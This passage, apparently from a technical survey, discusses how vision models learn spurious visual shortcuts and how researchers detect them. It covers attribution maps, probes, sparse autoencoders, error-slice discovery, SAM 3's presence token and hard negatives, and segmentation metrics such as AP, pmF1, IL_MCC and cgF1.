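A neuron with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevance values add up to the original score.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied this method to two classifiers that both recognised horses well. The maps for a neural network concentrated on the horse and rider, while those for an older type of classifier concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Editing the photographs confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that classifier's "horse" score and barely affected the network's, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's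 answer from "car" to "horse".

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically. They computed a map for each image, shrank the maps to a common size and used spectral clustering to group similar ones. The clustering produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and the gaps between successive eigenvalues indicate how many distinct groups there are. A person then examines the groups. The horse maps fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones.

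The clustering also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps by hand. The neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the image borders to make the pictures square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and changing how the software added it strongly affected the network's predictions.

The tag split into two groups because it sat in different places in upright and wide photographs. Cues whose position varies more are harder to find this way. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore combines attribution maps with maps of the image's segments, and reports finding a shortcut that the model relied on but that barely affected accuracy. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) takes a more direct approach, removing image patches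 one at a time and measuring the change in the output. On ImageNet, the same architecture's reliance on misleading cues varied greatly with how it had been trained.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a visible tag in a fixed place. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would help someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a background blur in X-rays and dog photographs, and compared networks that relied on these cues with normal ones. For networks that relied on the tag or the stripes, the explanation maps highlighted the cue when it was in the image. None of the four mapping methods reliably revealed the blur.

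The maps also falsely suggested reliance on a shortcut. On tagged dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.71–0.88 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.73–0.81 for the network that ignored it, so a person could hardly tell from a map which network had produced it.

The evidence on unknown cues is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. On images without the tag, three of the four methods produced maps that differed considerably between the two kinds of network, with a similarity of 0.32–0.42. In principle, somebody could notice this difference, but they couldn't conclude from it that a tag was responsible, and two normal networks might also differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for the same situation and argues that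 some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

A user study is better evidence of what people notice. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When a classifier relied on a planted cue, people who hadn't been warned about possible cues gave it a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw an explanation based on named concepts.

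### Probes, concept directions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal features to predict the cue. Achara and colleagues averaged a segmentation model's features over the pixels of each bird and used them to predict whether the background was land or water. The background was easier to predict when the model had been trained on images in which bird and background usually matched than when it had been trained on balanced images. But a model can carry information it never uses, so a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

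Similar classifiers can help locate where a model's reliance on a shortcut begins. *SpurLens* (2025) trained them on the output of the vision encoder in Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The accuracy gap between images with and without the misleading cue was about as large for these classifiers as for the whole model, which suggests that the reliance begins at least partly in the encoder rather than in the language component.

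Concept directions come closer to measuring whether a model uses a concept. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, such as stripes, and find the direction in feature space that separates them. They then measure how the class score changes as the features move in that direction. In the planted-cue experiments, this method detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps did. It struggled to detect the blur even when they tested for it, and it revealed none of the planted cues when they tested only ordinary medical concepts.

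A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that rewrites a feature vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The version in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) computes

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. The dictionary has four times as many units as h has numbers, and k is 32. The study concerns false alarms about construction workers near excavators. It ranked the dictionary units on one set of images by how well they indicated a worker, an excavator or a hazard, then checked them on another set, because some of the thousands of units would otherwise seem to match a label by chance.

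Someone still has to interpret the units in a sparse autoencoder. *BlueGlass* (2025) applies one to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase names. One unit responded strongly to boxes containing hands, and *BlueGlass* suggests that the detector may sometimes use a hand as a cue for a nearby object. That is a reasonable lead, but a unit's activity doesn't show how the detector uses it.

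Switching units off provides better evidence. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects units that are more active on images with a known misleading cue, sets them to zero and measures how each group's accuracy changes. If accuracy rises for the group where it was lowest, CLIP was using something in those units, although they may encode more than the cue. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) aims to automate this selection by mapping connections between concepts inside a vision transformer and separating concepts that influence a class from those that are often active alongside it. Its examples include shortcuts for freight cars and hummingbirds.

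### Searching for failing subgroups

Without cue labels, it is difficult to work out which cue a model has learned, as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out. Error-slice discovery starts from the mistakes instead. An error slice is a recognisable subgroup of images on which the model does unusually badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) writes the condition as

E[loss | slice] > E[loss] + ε,

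where E is the average and ε is a chosen margin. The search needs images from outside the training set, because models make too few mistakes on images they have already learned.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for conditions that might cause errors in detection and segmentation models. A language model generates some of these conditions, such as "bicycle at night", and others come from descriptions of image regions. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

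To test methods for discovering subgroups of images on which models fail, three researchers defined 42 such subgroups, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the examples. The usual measure is Precision@10, which matches each known subgroup with the closest discovered subgroup and counts how many of the discovered subgroup's ten highest-ranked images belong to the known one. *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds a measure of the whole matched subgroup, because the top ten images may not represent the rest.

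On detection, the new method had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. The new method scored 0.79 on missed objects and 0.64 on false detections, which are the closer parallel to accepting a false phrase. It proposed 102 subgroups, which covered 90% of the known ones, and 74% of its proposals were relevant. The earlier method proposed 3,666 combinations of tags, which covered 71% of the known subgroups, and 36% of its proposals were relevant.

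These figures probably overstate how well the method works. For every object outside the 42 subgroups, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answer, so unrelated errors couldn't interfere with the search. They also used one language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, both to generate conditions and to judge whether the results were relevant. Precision@10 was 0.62 with only the language model's suggestions and 0.21 with only those derived from the images. The method is therefore best at finding failures that someone could have guessed, and would be less useful for finding something like the blue padding around aeroplanes.

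A broad search also turns up chance patterns. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 possible subgroups, of which 20 are real, and the test has a 5% chance of accepting each false one. Even if it finds all 20 real subgroups, it also accepts about 49 false ones, so about 71% of the findings are wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong findings, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) treats it as a key measure of reliability. Zhang and colleagues tried a standard correction for it and report that their results remained stable.

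Other searches generate new test cases. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a model to ask questions that a vision-language model will get wrong, and reports an average failure rate of 48.27% across 126 skills. Because the search favours difficult questions, this rate measures how well the search finds failures, not how often users would encounter them.

### Causes, correlations and masks

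To show that a cue causes an error, researchers have to change the cue, or the internal features that represent it, and see the answer change. Image edits, patch removal and switching off units can all show this, provided the controls rule out side effects. Group scores on unedited photographs, probes and error slices show only that errors or features occur together with a cue. Partial-input tests show that a cue is enough to produce an answer, and attribution maps help researchers choose which cues to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues used attribution maps to identify a suspected cue, then edited images to confirm that the model relied on it, which is generally a sensible order.

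Group splits, edits and partial inputs need only a model's output, so they carry over easily to text-prompted segmentation once researchers decide which output to measure. For a misleading prompt, they measure whether the confidence score passes the threshold. Attribution maps need more care because each one explains a single number, and a mask has a number for every pixel. Researchers can trace back the confidence score to study why SAM 3 accepted "polar bear", or a pixel's score to study why it drew an edge there. Probes and sparse autoencoders work on internal features, so they apply whatever the output is. For error slices, Zhang and colleagues draw a box around the wrongly marked pixels and treat it as one case.

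*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) showed that segmentation models could rely on calipers, measurement marks that clinicians leave on images. The models could also use a combination of padding and training images cropped around the centre as a shortcut.

Achara and colleagues adapted the Waterbirds test to segmentation. They trained models to mark landbirds and waterbirds as separate classes. Bird and background matched in 95% of the training pictures for some models and 50% for the controls. They tested all the models on equal numbers of pictures of each combination of bird and background. The models trained on 95% matching pictures still found the birds but confused the two kinds more often. In one typical comparison, the share of bird pixels assigned to the wrong kind of bird rose from 5.7% in the control to 12.6%, while the share missed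 entirely rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%.

The effect was weaker on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, where the cue was an indoor or outdoor setting. Biased training increased the share of pixels given the wrong animal's label in six of eight comparisons and reduced it in two. When Achara and colleagues blanked out the backgrounds at test time, biased training still tended to cause somewhat more confusion between classes, especially with the birds. The background can't have misled the models in those pictures, so they had probably learned less about the animals themselves, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts.

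## How a text-prompted segmenter decides where and whether

Achara and colleagues' bird models gave every pixel one of a few fixed labels, so finding a bird and naming it were parts of a single prediction. SAM 3, which Carion and colleagues describe in detail, scores regions that might fit the phrase and separately estimates whether the concept occurs anywhere in the picture. It then multiplies the two numbers.

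### From a photograph and a phrase to candidate objects

Roughly 750 million of SAM 3's about 850 million weights belong to the Perception Encoder, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors (lists of numbers). Carion and colleagues trained the pair on 5.4 billion images with accompanying text, in much the same way as CLIP, so SAM 3 may rely on some of the same misleading cues.

The image network takes a picture of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels and produces a vector for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, 5,184 in all. The text network produces a vector for each word or part of a word. The phrase does not affect the image vectors at this stage, so they are the same whether the phrase is "teddy bear" or "polar bear".

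Six layers called the fusion encoder then mix the phrase into the image by cross-attention. Each patch takes in information from the words, weighted by how well each word matches it. In simplified form, the new vector for patch i is

xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d).

The network computes qᵢ from patch i, and kⱼ and vⱼ from word j; d is the number of entries in each q and k. If the scaled match qᵢ·kⱼ / √d is 2 for "bear" and 0 for "polar", the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The patch can still receive information about "polar" through the vector for "bear", because the text network processes words from left to right and that vector already contains information about the preceding word.

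The next component, the decoder, starts with 200 object queries, which are learned vectors that each come to represent one possible object. Over six more layers, the queries exchange information with one another and draw on the phrase and the altered image vectors. Each query ends up with a box and a score for how well its object matches the phrase. During training, an algorithm pairs every true object with the query that fits it best. Training then raises the scores of the paired queries and lowers the rest.

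SAM 3 draws a mask by comparing a query's vector with the features of every pixel and keeping the pixels that match. A parallel output marks all the pixels that fit the phrase without separating individual objects. Wu and colleagues used this second output to show that SAM 3 can locate camouflaged objects that it then rejects.

### The presence score

Recognising an object often requires the rest of the picture, while drawing its outline depends mostly on what is nearby. Carion and colleagues argue that making each query do both jobs harms localisation. They therefore added one more learned vector, the presence token, which passes through the decoder alongside the queries. As *TAG* (2026) sets out, a small network then converts this token into a single presence score for the phrase. The full calculation is

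P(query i matches the phrase) = P(query i matches | the concept is in the image) × P(the concept is in the image).

The equation is exact because nothing can match the phrase unless the concept is in the image. Each query supplies its own first factor, and the presence token supplies the second, which is the same for all 200 queries. The table shows how this could work for the teddy bear, using invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

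| Phrase and picture | Best query's score | Presence score | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Teddy bear", in the snow | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | correct mask |
| "Polar bear", in the snow | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | false mask |
| "Polar bear", in a living room | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.17 | no mask |

The query's score for "polar bear" is high both in rooms and in snow because it is conditional: it estimates how likely the toy is to be the match if the picture contains a polar bear, and a bear-shaped toy is the obvious candidate. Carion and colleagues deliberately trained the scores this way. When a phrase is false of a training image, they update only the presence score, not the query scores. They also train the pixel map only on true phrases. The prompt "polar bear" should therefore produce an accurate outline of the toy, and the model must rely mainly on the presence score to reject the phrase.

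A low query score can also prevent a false mask, because the product of the presence and query scores can exceed 0.5 only if both scores do. If a training photograph contains a real polar bear and a toy one, training for "polar bear" lowers the score of the query on the toy. What the model learns from such photographs could also lower the query score when the toy appears alone.

Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3's detector for about 95,000 steps before adding the presence token, then for about 5,000 more at one-fortieth of the earlier learning rate. Their experiments without the token show that queries can learn to reject false phrases, and the finished model may have kept some of that ability. Fixing the presence score at 1 and counting how many more false phrases SAM 3 accepts could test this.

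The presence score does not prevent the model from masking the wrong object when the concept is also in the picture. If a live polar bear is next to the toy, the presence score should be close to 1, and only the query scores can keep the toy out of the result.

Carion and colleagues introduced the presence token partly because "contextual cues from the entire image are important" for recognition. Snow, for example, makes a half-hidden polar bear easier to recognise, but it could also raise the presence score for a toy. The design makes this kind of shortcut possible but not inevitable. SAM 3 rejected more than nine in ten false phrases when Liang and colleagues changed only the surroundings.

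SAM 3 also evaluates each phrase separately, so a high score for "teddy bear" does not lower the score for "polar bear". In *CoCo-SAM3*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) show a photograph in which SAM 3's masks for "sofa" and "towel" compete for the same area. They argue that the mask values mostly reflect how easily a region can be separated from its surroundings, and that values for different phrases are not on a common scale.

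Another component handles phrases that can be read two ways. If half the annotators read a phrase one way and half the other, a model can minimise its loss by returning both readings at 50% confidence. Carion and colleagues therefore trained two alternative outputs, updated only the one with the lower loss on each example, and trained a classifier to choose between them. This reduced overlapping masks by 15%. The component adjusts the query scores but not the presence score, so it helps determine which object a phrase refers to more than whether the image contains that object.

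### Pipelines that draw a box first

Two-stage systems use one model to detect objects and another to outline them. In Grounded SAM 2, Grounding DINO produces boxes with confidence scores, and SAM 2 outlines the object in each box whose score passes the threshold. Other systems combine the detector OWLv2 with the original SAM in the same way.

When a detector passes its boxes to SAM 2, SAM 2 never receives the phrase, so if the detector draws the same box for "teddy bear" and "polar bear", SAM 2 returns the same mask for both. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes SAM 2 as working from geometry, with no understanding of categories or attributes. A clean outline from this pipeline is therefore no evidence that the phrase describes the object correctly. In SAM 3, the phrase alters the image features before the model draws a mask, so a wrong phrase could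 in principle produce a worse mask.

Carion and colleagues compared several systems on SA-Co/Gold, a test with about 169,000 pairs of images and phrases. In 84% of the pairs, nothing in the image matches the phrase. For systems that were detectors, they used the original SAM to turn the boxes into masks. The IL_MCC score measures recognition, or whether a model returns a mask when the phrase has a match and none when it doesn't. It ignores the shape of the masks, and is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions unrelated to the truth. The pmF1 score measures localisation from 0 to 100, using only the pairs with a match.

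| | Recognition (IL_MCC) | Localisation (pmF1) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (smallest version) + SAM | 0.15 | 16.2 |
| OWLv2 + SAM | 0.46 | 36.8 |
| OWLv2, version partly trained on LVIS, + SAM | 0.57 | 42.0 |
| DINO-X | 0.38 | 55.2 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 |
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 |

DINO-X, a segmentation model, localised objects better than both versions of OWLv2 but was worse at recognition. Ranking the models by mask quality alone would therefore mislead readers about which one to trust when a prompt names something that isn't in the image.

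SAM 3's lead doesn't show that a single model is inherently better than a pipeline. Unlike the detectors, SAM 3 had trained on data from the process that produced the test. Carion and colleagues also chose the detectors' thresholds using a different dataset, LVIS.

They found that Grounding DINO performed much better with many phrases at once than with one at a time, so they gave it 30 per image. A likely reason is that the phrases compete for each box. A detector can assign the toy's box to "teddy bear" if that phrase is on the list, but not if the only phrase is "polar bear".

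### What changes recognition and what changes localisation

An ablation removes or varies one part of a model or its training to measure that part's effect. Carion and colleagues ran one ablation on the presence token and another on the number of hard negatives, which are false phrases that an earlier version of SAM 3 had accepted. The two ablations used different training runs, so the scores are comparable only within each half of the table.

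| | Recognition (IL_MCC) | Localisation (pmF1) |
|---|---|---|
| Without presence token | 0.77 | 65.4 |
| With presence token | 0.82 | 63.4 |
| | | |
| No hard negatives | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 per image | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 per image | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 per image | 0.68 | 62.8 |

Hard negatives had a much larger effect. They raised recognition by 0.24, with three-quarters of the gain coming from the first five per image, but barely changed localisation. Localisation still had room to improve in these smaller experiments. In the same set-up, adding the main training dataset to a collection of existing ones raised localisation from 50.4 to 64.0 and recognition from 0.46 to 0.71. More and better masks improve both abilities, while false phrases improve only recognition. A team could therefore train a model that draws excellent outlines but is poor at rejecting false phrases.

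The models in the hard-negative experiment had no presence token, so a model can learn recognition from false phrases without one. Carion and colleagues say the token is especially effective in combination with hard negatives. This is plausible, but the two ablations don't test it because neither varies both the token and the hard negatives.

The presence token lowered the localisation score, pmF1, from 65.4 to 63.4, but this small drop may reflect wrongly rejected phrases rather than worse outlines. The metric counts only masks with a final confidence above 0.5, so if the presence score wrongly rejects a true phrase, every matching object in the picture counts as missed, however good the discarded masks were. When Carion and colleagues replaced SAM 3's presence score with one from a separate checking model, pmF1 rose from 65.9 to 70.8 before they removed any bad masks, which shows that at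 least part of pmF1 depends on recognition.

Counting experiments support this reading. In counting tasks, the named object is known to be present, so the presence score can only reduce accuracy. An internal version of SAM 3 counted correctly on 94.0% of images in the CountBench test without the presence score and 89.3% with it. On PixMo-Count, another counting test, the figures were 86.3% and 85.2%. Developers can switch the score off by setting it to 1, but doing so when the named object might be absent would remove SAM 3's main defence against false phrases.

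Carion and colleagues also tested their decision not to train query scores on false phrases. Most detectors of this type train every query to give a low score when the concept is absent. Adding this training to a model with a presence token gave a recognition score of 0.81 and a localisation score of 64.2, compared with 0.82 and 65.5 for their method, so it brought no overall benefit. The result is an average over all kinds of false phrase, and it could be different for phrases that a misleading cue supports.

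### Where the hard negatives come from

Carion and colleagues generate hard negatives from phrases that human or automated annotators have verified as true of an image. In one method, they look up the phrase in a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts, built from the public database Wikidata, and take related entries. "Gray Siamese cat" might lead to "tabby cat", "Chihuahua" or "dog". In the other, they prompt Llama 4, a language model that accepts images, to suggest things that look similar.

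The current version of SAM 3 then tries each candidate. Suppose the true phrase is "teddy bear" and the candidate is "polar bear". If SAM 3 returns no mask, the process discards the candidate as too easy. If the mask largely covers the toy, the process keeps the candidate. A mask elsewhere doesn't qualify, because it might mark a real polar bear.

The remaining phrases are those for which SAM 3 marked the right object under the wrong name. The training data therefore target the error in the teddy bear example on a large scale. The main dataset has 146 million image-phrase pairs, of which 88.5% are false, though not all of the false pairs are hard negatives.

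It is less clear whether the hard negatives include many phrases that a misleading cue on the object supports. The catalogue finds relatives by meaning, and a teddy bear's closest relatives are probably other toys, not wild animals. Llama 4 suggests visually similar concepts, so it is more likely to produce "polar bear". The filter would keep that suggestion whenever SAM 3 wrongly accepted it, but it doesn't record whether fur, outline or snow caused the error. Carion and colleagues don't break down the hard negatives by cue.

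Of the 20 false phrases listed for one automatically labelled image, eleven mention a colour, as in "a blue and yellow post" and "large orange and white boat". Others name a different kind of object, such as "Zamboni ice resurfacer". These phrases mostly test colour and category, and only one, "the small folded paper package", names a material. However, one image is weak evidence about millions.

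One part of SA-Co/Gold comes closer to testing cues on the object by changing the noun or the adjective in a true phrase, so that "pink rose" becomes "pink flamingo" or "red rose". "Pink flamingo" pairs a colour that is in the picture with an object that isn't. SAM 3's recognition score on this part was 0.76, compared with 0.95 for people. The gap of 0.19 is tied with that of one other part as the widest of the seven. The score covers true phrases and both kinds of swap, so it doesn't measure how often the colour alone misled the model.

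Ordinary photographs almost never show a cat with an elephant's skin, so few hard negatives can train SAM 3 to reject the phrase "elephant" for such an image. The search for hard negatives also finds only phrases that the current model gets wrong. Carion and colleagues retrained SAM 3 six times in one phase of data collection and seven in the next, each time on data that included the latest errors, so the final model still has the errors that the search missed. The later SAM 3.1 has a newly trained detector, so its errors may differ.

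Some phrases are also unsuitable as hard negatives because annotators may disagree about whether they apply to the image. For example, when someone stands next to a painting of a person, Carion and colleagues accept either answer to whether "person" includes the painted figure. Statues, toys and scale models raise the same question, and labeling them inconsistently would train the presence score on conflicting examples.

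## How the gap between localisation and grounding is scored

When every phrase in a test is true of its image, a model's score doesn't depend on how it handles false phrases, and the best strategy is to return a mask every time. A model that accepts every phrase can score as well as one that rejects false phrases if their masks for the true phrases are equally good.

Carion and colleagues report only a localisation score for the biomedical part of their benchmark because, they say, it has no false phrases. However, their own statistics list 71.8% of its pairs as negative. SAM 3's score of 55.4 out of 100 on this part doesn't measure how often the model would mark a kind of cell that isn't in the picture.

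Training on true phrases alone can also weaken a model's ability to reject false ones. Falcon Perception is a segmentation model that first outputs a marker for "present" or "absent" and then lists any matching objects. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts. They used only true phrases, so every attempt began with "present" and training kept reinforcing that marker. The model gradually lost its ability to recognise when an object was absent. Leaving the two markers out of the training update prevented this.

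### Average precision

Average precision (AP), the usual score for detection and segmentation, can fail to reflect false masks even when a test includes false phrases. To compute AP for one phrase, researchers sort the model's masks across the test set by confidence, highest first. At each point in the list, precision is the share of masks so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve.

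Confidence affects average precision (AP) only through the order in which it ranks the masks. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives the example of a model that returns nine correct masks and one false one for ten objects. If the false mask has the highest confidence, AP is 0.81. If it has the lowest, AP is 0.90, the same as if the model had never returned it.

AP therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how well confidence scores match the chance of being right. Suppose a test set contains ten polar bears and 100 teddy bears. For "polar bear", a model outlines every real bear with a confidence of 0.95 and every toy with 0.90. AP is a perfect 1, but at a confidence threshold of 0.5 the model returns 110 masks, 100 of them wrong. Lowering the toys' confidence to 0.10 would remove all the errors and leave AP unchanged. If the test set had no real polar bears, AP for the phrase would be undefined,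 because calculating recall would require dividing by zero.

*LexiDet-OVD* (2026), which tests how wording affects detectors, computes average precision from every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, far below any threshold a user would choose. Its separate count of false boxes is more informative here. On 100 photographs, the detector OWL-ViT returned at least one box for 649 of 17,947 queries about absent classes (3.6%).

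False phrases can have little effect on AP in practice. SAM 3's box AP is 56.4 on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 object categories. It rose to 58.8 when Carion and colleagues scored only the categories present in each image. The difference may be small partly because SAM 3 rarely accepts ordinary absent categories, which are easier to reject than misleading ones.

A detector can also get partial credit for labels it can't tell apart. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) describes this problem in a test with hard negatives. If a model draws the same box for the true label and the false one, one of its two answers is correct and its precision is 0.50. A modified score, NMS-AP, removes overlapping boxes regardless of label, so that only the most confident answer for each object counts. But this compares the labels with each other instead of testing whether the model accepts or rejects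 each one. A model passes if it gives a toy bear 0.95 for "teddy bear" and 0.90 for "polar bear", although a user who types only "polar bear" still gets a mask.

### Separate scores for localisation and recognition

Carion and colleagues also object that AP is unreliable for a test with tens of thousands of phrases. Most of these phrases occur only once, so an average of their AP scores is mostly noise. An alternative is F1 at a fixed threshold, which combines precision and recall:

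F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

In the F1 formula, TP is the number of correct masks, FP the number of false masks and FN the number of missed objects. F1 does not count the cases where a model correctly returns nothing. A model might find 80 of 100 objects, add no false masks on true phrases, and return one mask for each of the 21% of false phrases it accepts. The same model would then have an F1 of 0.80 on a test with 100 false phrases and 0.43 on a test with 900.

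Carion and colleagues use two scores, both based only on masks with a confidence above 0.5. The first, positive micro F1 (pmF1), measures localisation on phrases that describe something in the image. An algorithm pairs predicted masks with true ones to maximise their total IoU, and a pair counts as correct if its IoU reaches a given cut-off. "Micro" means adding up the counts for all the images before computing F1, so a photograph of 50 birds has more influence than a photograph of one. The final pmF1 is the average over ten cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95.

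The second score, for recognition, is the image-level Matthews correlation coefficient (IL_MCC). With TP, FP, TN and FN now counting yes-or-no decisions about whether to return any mask,

IL_MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

IL_MCC can also be negative, down to −1 if every decision is wrong. The main score, classification-gated F1 (cgF1), multiplies the two, with pmF1 written as a fraction:

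cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC.

The correlation is simpler when a test has equal numbers of valid and false prompts, as Liang and colleagues' does. Write TPR for the share of valid prompts the model accepts and FPR for the share of false ones. With n prompts of each kind, TP is n·TPR, FP is n·FPR, FN is n(1 − TPR) and TN is n(1 − FPR). Substituting these and cancelling n² gives

MCC = (TPR − FPR) / √((TPR + FPR)(2 − TPR − FPR)).

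The table compares two invented models with the same pmF1.

| | Valid prompts accepted | Misleading prompts accepted | pmF1 | IL_MCC | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 21% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 38 |
| Model B | 100% | 94% | 0.65 | 0.18 | 11 |

For Model A, the correlation is 0.59 / √(1.01 × 0.99), or about 0.59. For Model B, it is 0.06 / √(1.94 × 0.06), or about 0.18. A test that used only valid prompts would rank the models equal on pmF1 and Model B higher on the number of prompts accepted.

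Models with the same pmF1 can differ in mask quality. Suppose there are 100 images with one object each, and each accepted prompt produces one mask. If Model A accepts only 80 of the prompts, about 73% of its masks must be correct, averaged over the cut-offs, to reach a pmF1 of 0.65. Model B accepts all 100 and reaches the same score with 65% correct. Wrongly rejecting a valid prompt lowers both pmF1 and IL_MCC, so cgF1 penalises this error twice. Accepting a false prompt lowers only IL_MCC.

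IL_MCC is negative when a model accepts misleading prompts more often than valid ones. Because cgF1 multiplies IL_MCC by pmF1, better masks then make cgF1 worse. With an IL_MCC of −0.2, raising pmF1 from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers cgF1 from −8 to −16. Most of the models that Liang and colleagues tested had a negative IL_MCC on images edited to change an object's material, so the size of a negative cgF1 is not useful for ranking them.

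Even IL_MCC depends on the share of false prompts. If 84% of the prompts were false, as in SA-Co/Gold, Model A's score would fall from 0.59 to 0.47 even if its acceptance rates stayed the same. A model's IL_MCC on Liang and colleagues' balanced test is therefore not directly comparable with its score on SA-Co/Gold.

The two parts of cgF1, pmF1 and IL_MCC, can rank real models differently. *Falcon Perception* (2026) reports that the original Falcon Perception has a pmF1 of 62.1 on SA-Co/Gold, not far below SAM 3's 66.1, but an IL_MCC of only 0.64, compared with SAM 3's 0.82. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports that Vision Banana, a model built from an image generator, has a slightly higher IL_MCC than SAM 3, at 0.84, but a pmF1 of only 56.0. Vision Banana was combined with a Gemini language model, which may account for some of its recognition ability.

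AP and cgF1 can also rank models differently on the same photographs. In Carion and colleagues' results for boxes on LVIS, a dataset with about 1,200 object categories, the version of OWLv2 partly trained on LVIS has a higher AP than another detector, LLMDet (45.5 against 42.0), but a lower cgF1 (30.2 against 39.3). Carion and colleagues chose both detectors' thresholds to maximise cgF1 on LVIS, so a carelessly chosen threshold doesn't explain the reversal. Perhaps no single threshold suits all of OWLv2's categories, which would lower its cgF1 but not its AP, because AP ranks detections separately within each category.

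Scores also depend on the annotations. For SA-Co/Gold, Carion and colleagues collected three sets of masks for each true phrase and score a model against whichever set best fits its answer. Human annotators scored 76.2 cgF1 when the best-matching pair of annotations was used, compared with 55.5 for randomly chosen pairs. Each hard negative has only one label, so a model is penalised for accepting the phrase even if another annotator might also have accepted it.

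### Where the false mask lands

IL_MCC counts any accepted mask for a false phrase as the same error, wherever the mask is. Liang and colleagues' classification separates these errors by location, using the confidence threshold t and the IoU cut-off τ:

| Prompt | Confidence | IoU with the object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | at least t | at least τ | object found |
| Valid | at least t | below τ | object missed |
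| Valid | below t | any | object missed |
| Misleading | at least t | at least τ | aligned false positive |
| Misleading | at least t | below τ | unaligned false positive |
| Misleading | below t | any | correct rejection |

Over N images, and so N misleading prompts, the aligned and unaligned false-positive rates are

AFPR = aligned false positives / N

UFPR = unaligned false positives / N.

Every accepted false mask is either aligned or unaligned, so AFPR + UFPR = FPR. Raising τ moves errors from AFPR to UFPR without changing the total. An unaligned mask can still cover the object. If the teddy bear covers 10,000 pixels and the mask covers the toy plus 30,000 pixels of snow, the IoU is 0.25, which is below Liang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3.

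The cut-off of 0.3 is low, but it doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Raising it to 0.7 for SAM 3 left AFPR nearly constant, with a change of less than 2.5 percentage points for the material edits. Most of SAM 3's aligned false masks must therefore fit the object closely. AFPR fell at a cut-off of 0.9, which many correct masks would also miss.

The aligned concept swap rate (ACSR) measures a more complete confusion, in which the model misses the object when given its correct name and marks it when given the false one:

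ACSR = (images with the object missed on the valid prompt and an aligned false positive on the misleading prompt) / N.

A corresponding rate, UCSR, counts images where the model misses the object under its correct name and the false mask is unaligned.

Suppose Model A finds the object in 80 of 100 images when given the valid prompt, and 20 of its 21 false positives are aligned. Its AFPR is 20% and its UFPR is 1%. The swap rate depends on how often the two errors occur in the same image. If they were independent, the expected rate would be 20% × 20% = 4%. A rate of 9% would mean the model tends to segment objects under the false name when it misses them under the correct one.

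Now suppose Model B finds the object in all 100 images and has 90 aligned false positives. Its AFPR is 90%, but its swap rate is zero because it never misses the object on a valid prompt. In general,

ACSR ≤ the smaller of AFPR and the share of valid prompts on which the model misses the object.

The second number is zero for a model that accepts every prompt and places its masks well, and the first is zero for a model that rejects every prompt. Both models get a perfect swap rate without distinguishing the phrases. Liang and colleagues therefore warn that Grounded SAM 2's low ACSR comes from accepting both prompts and should be read alongside its high FPR and AFPR.

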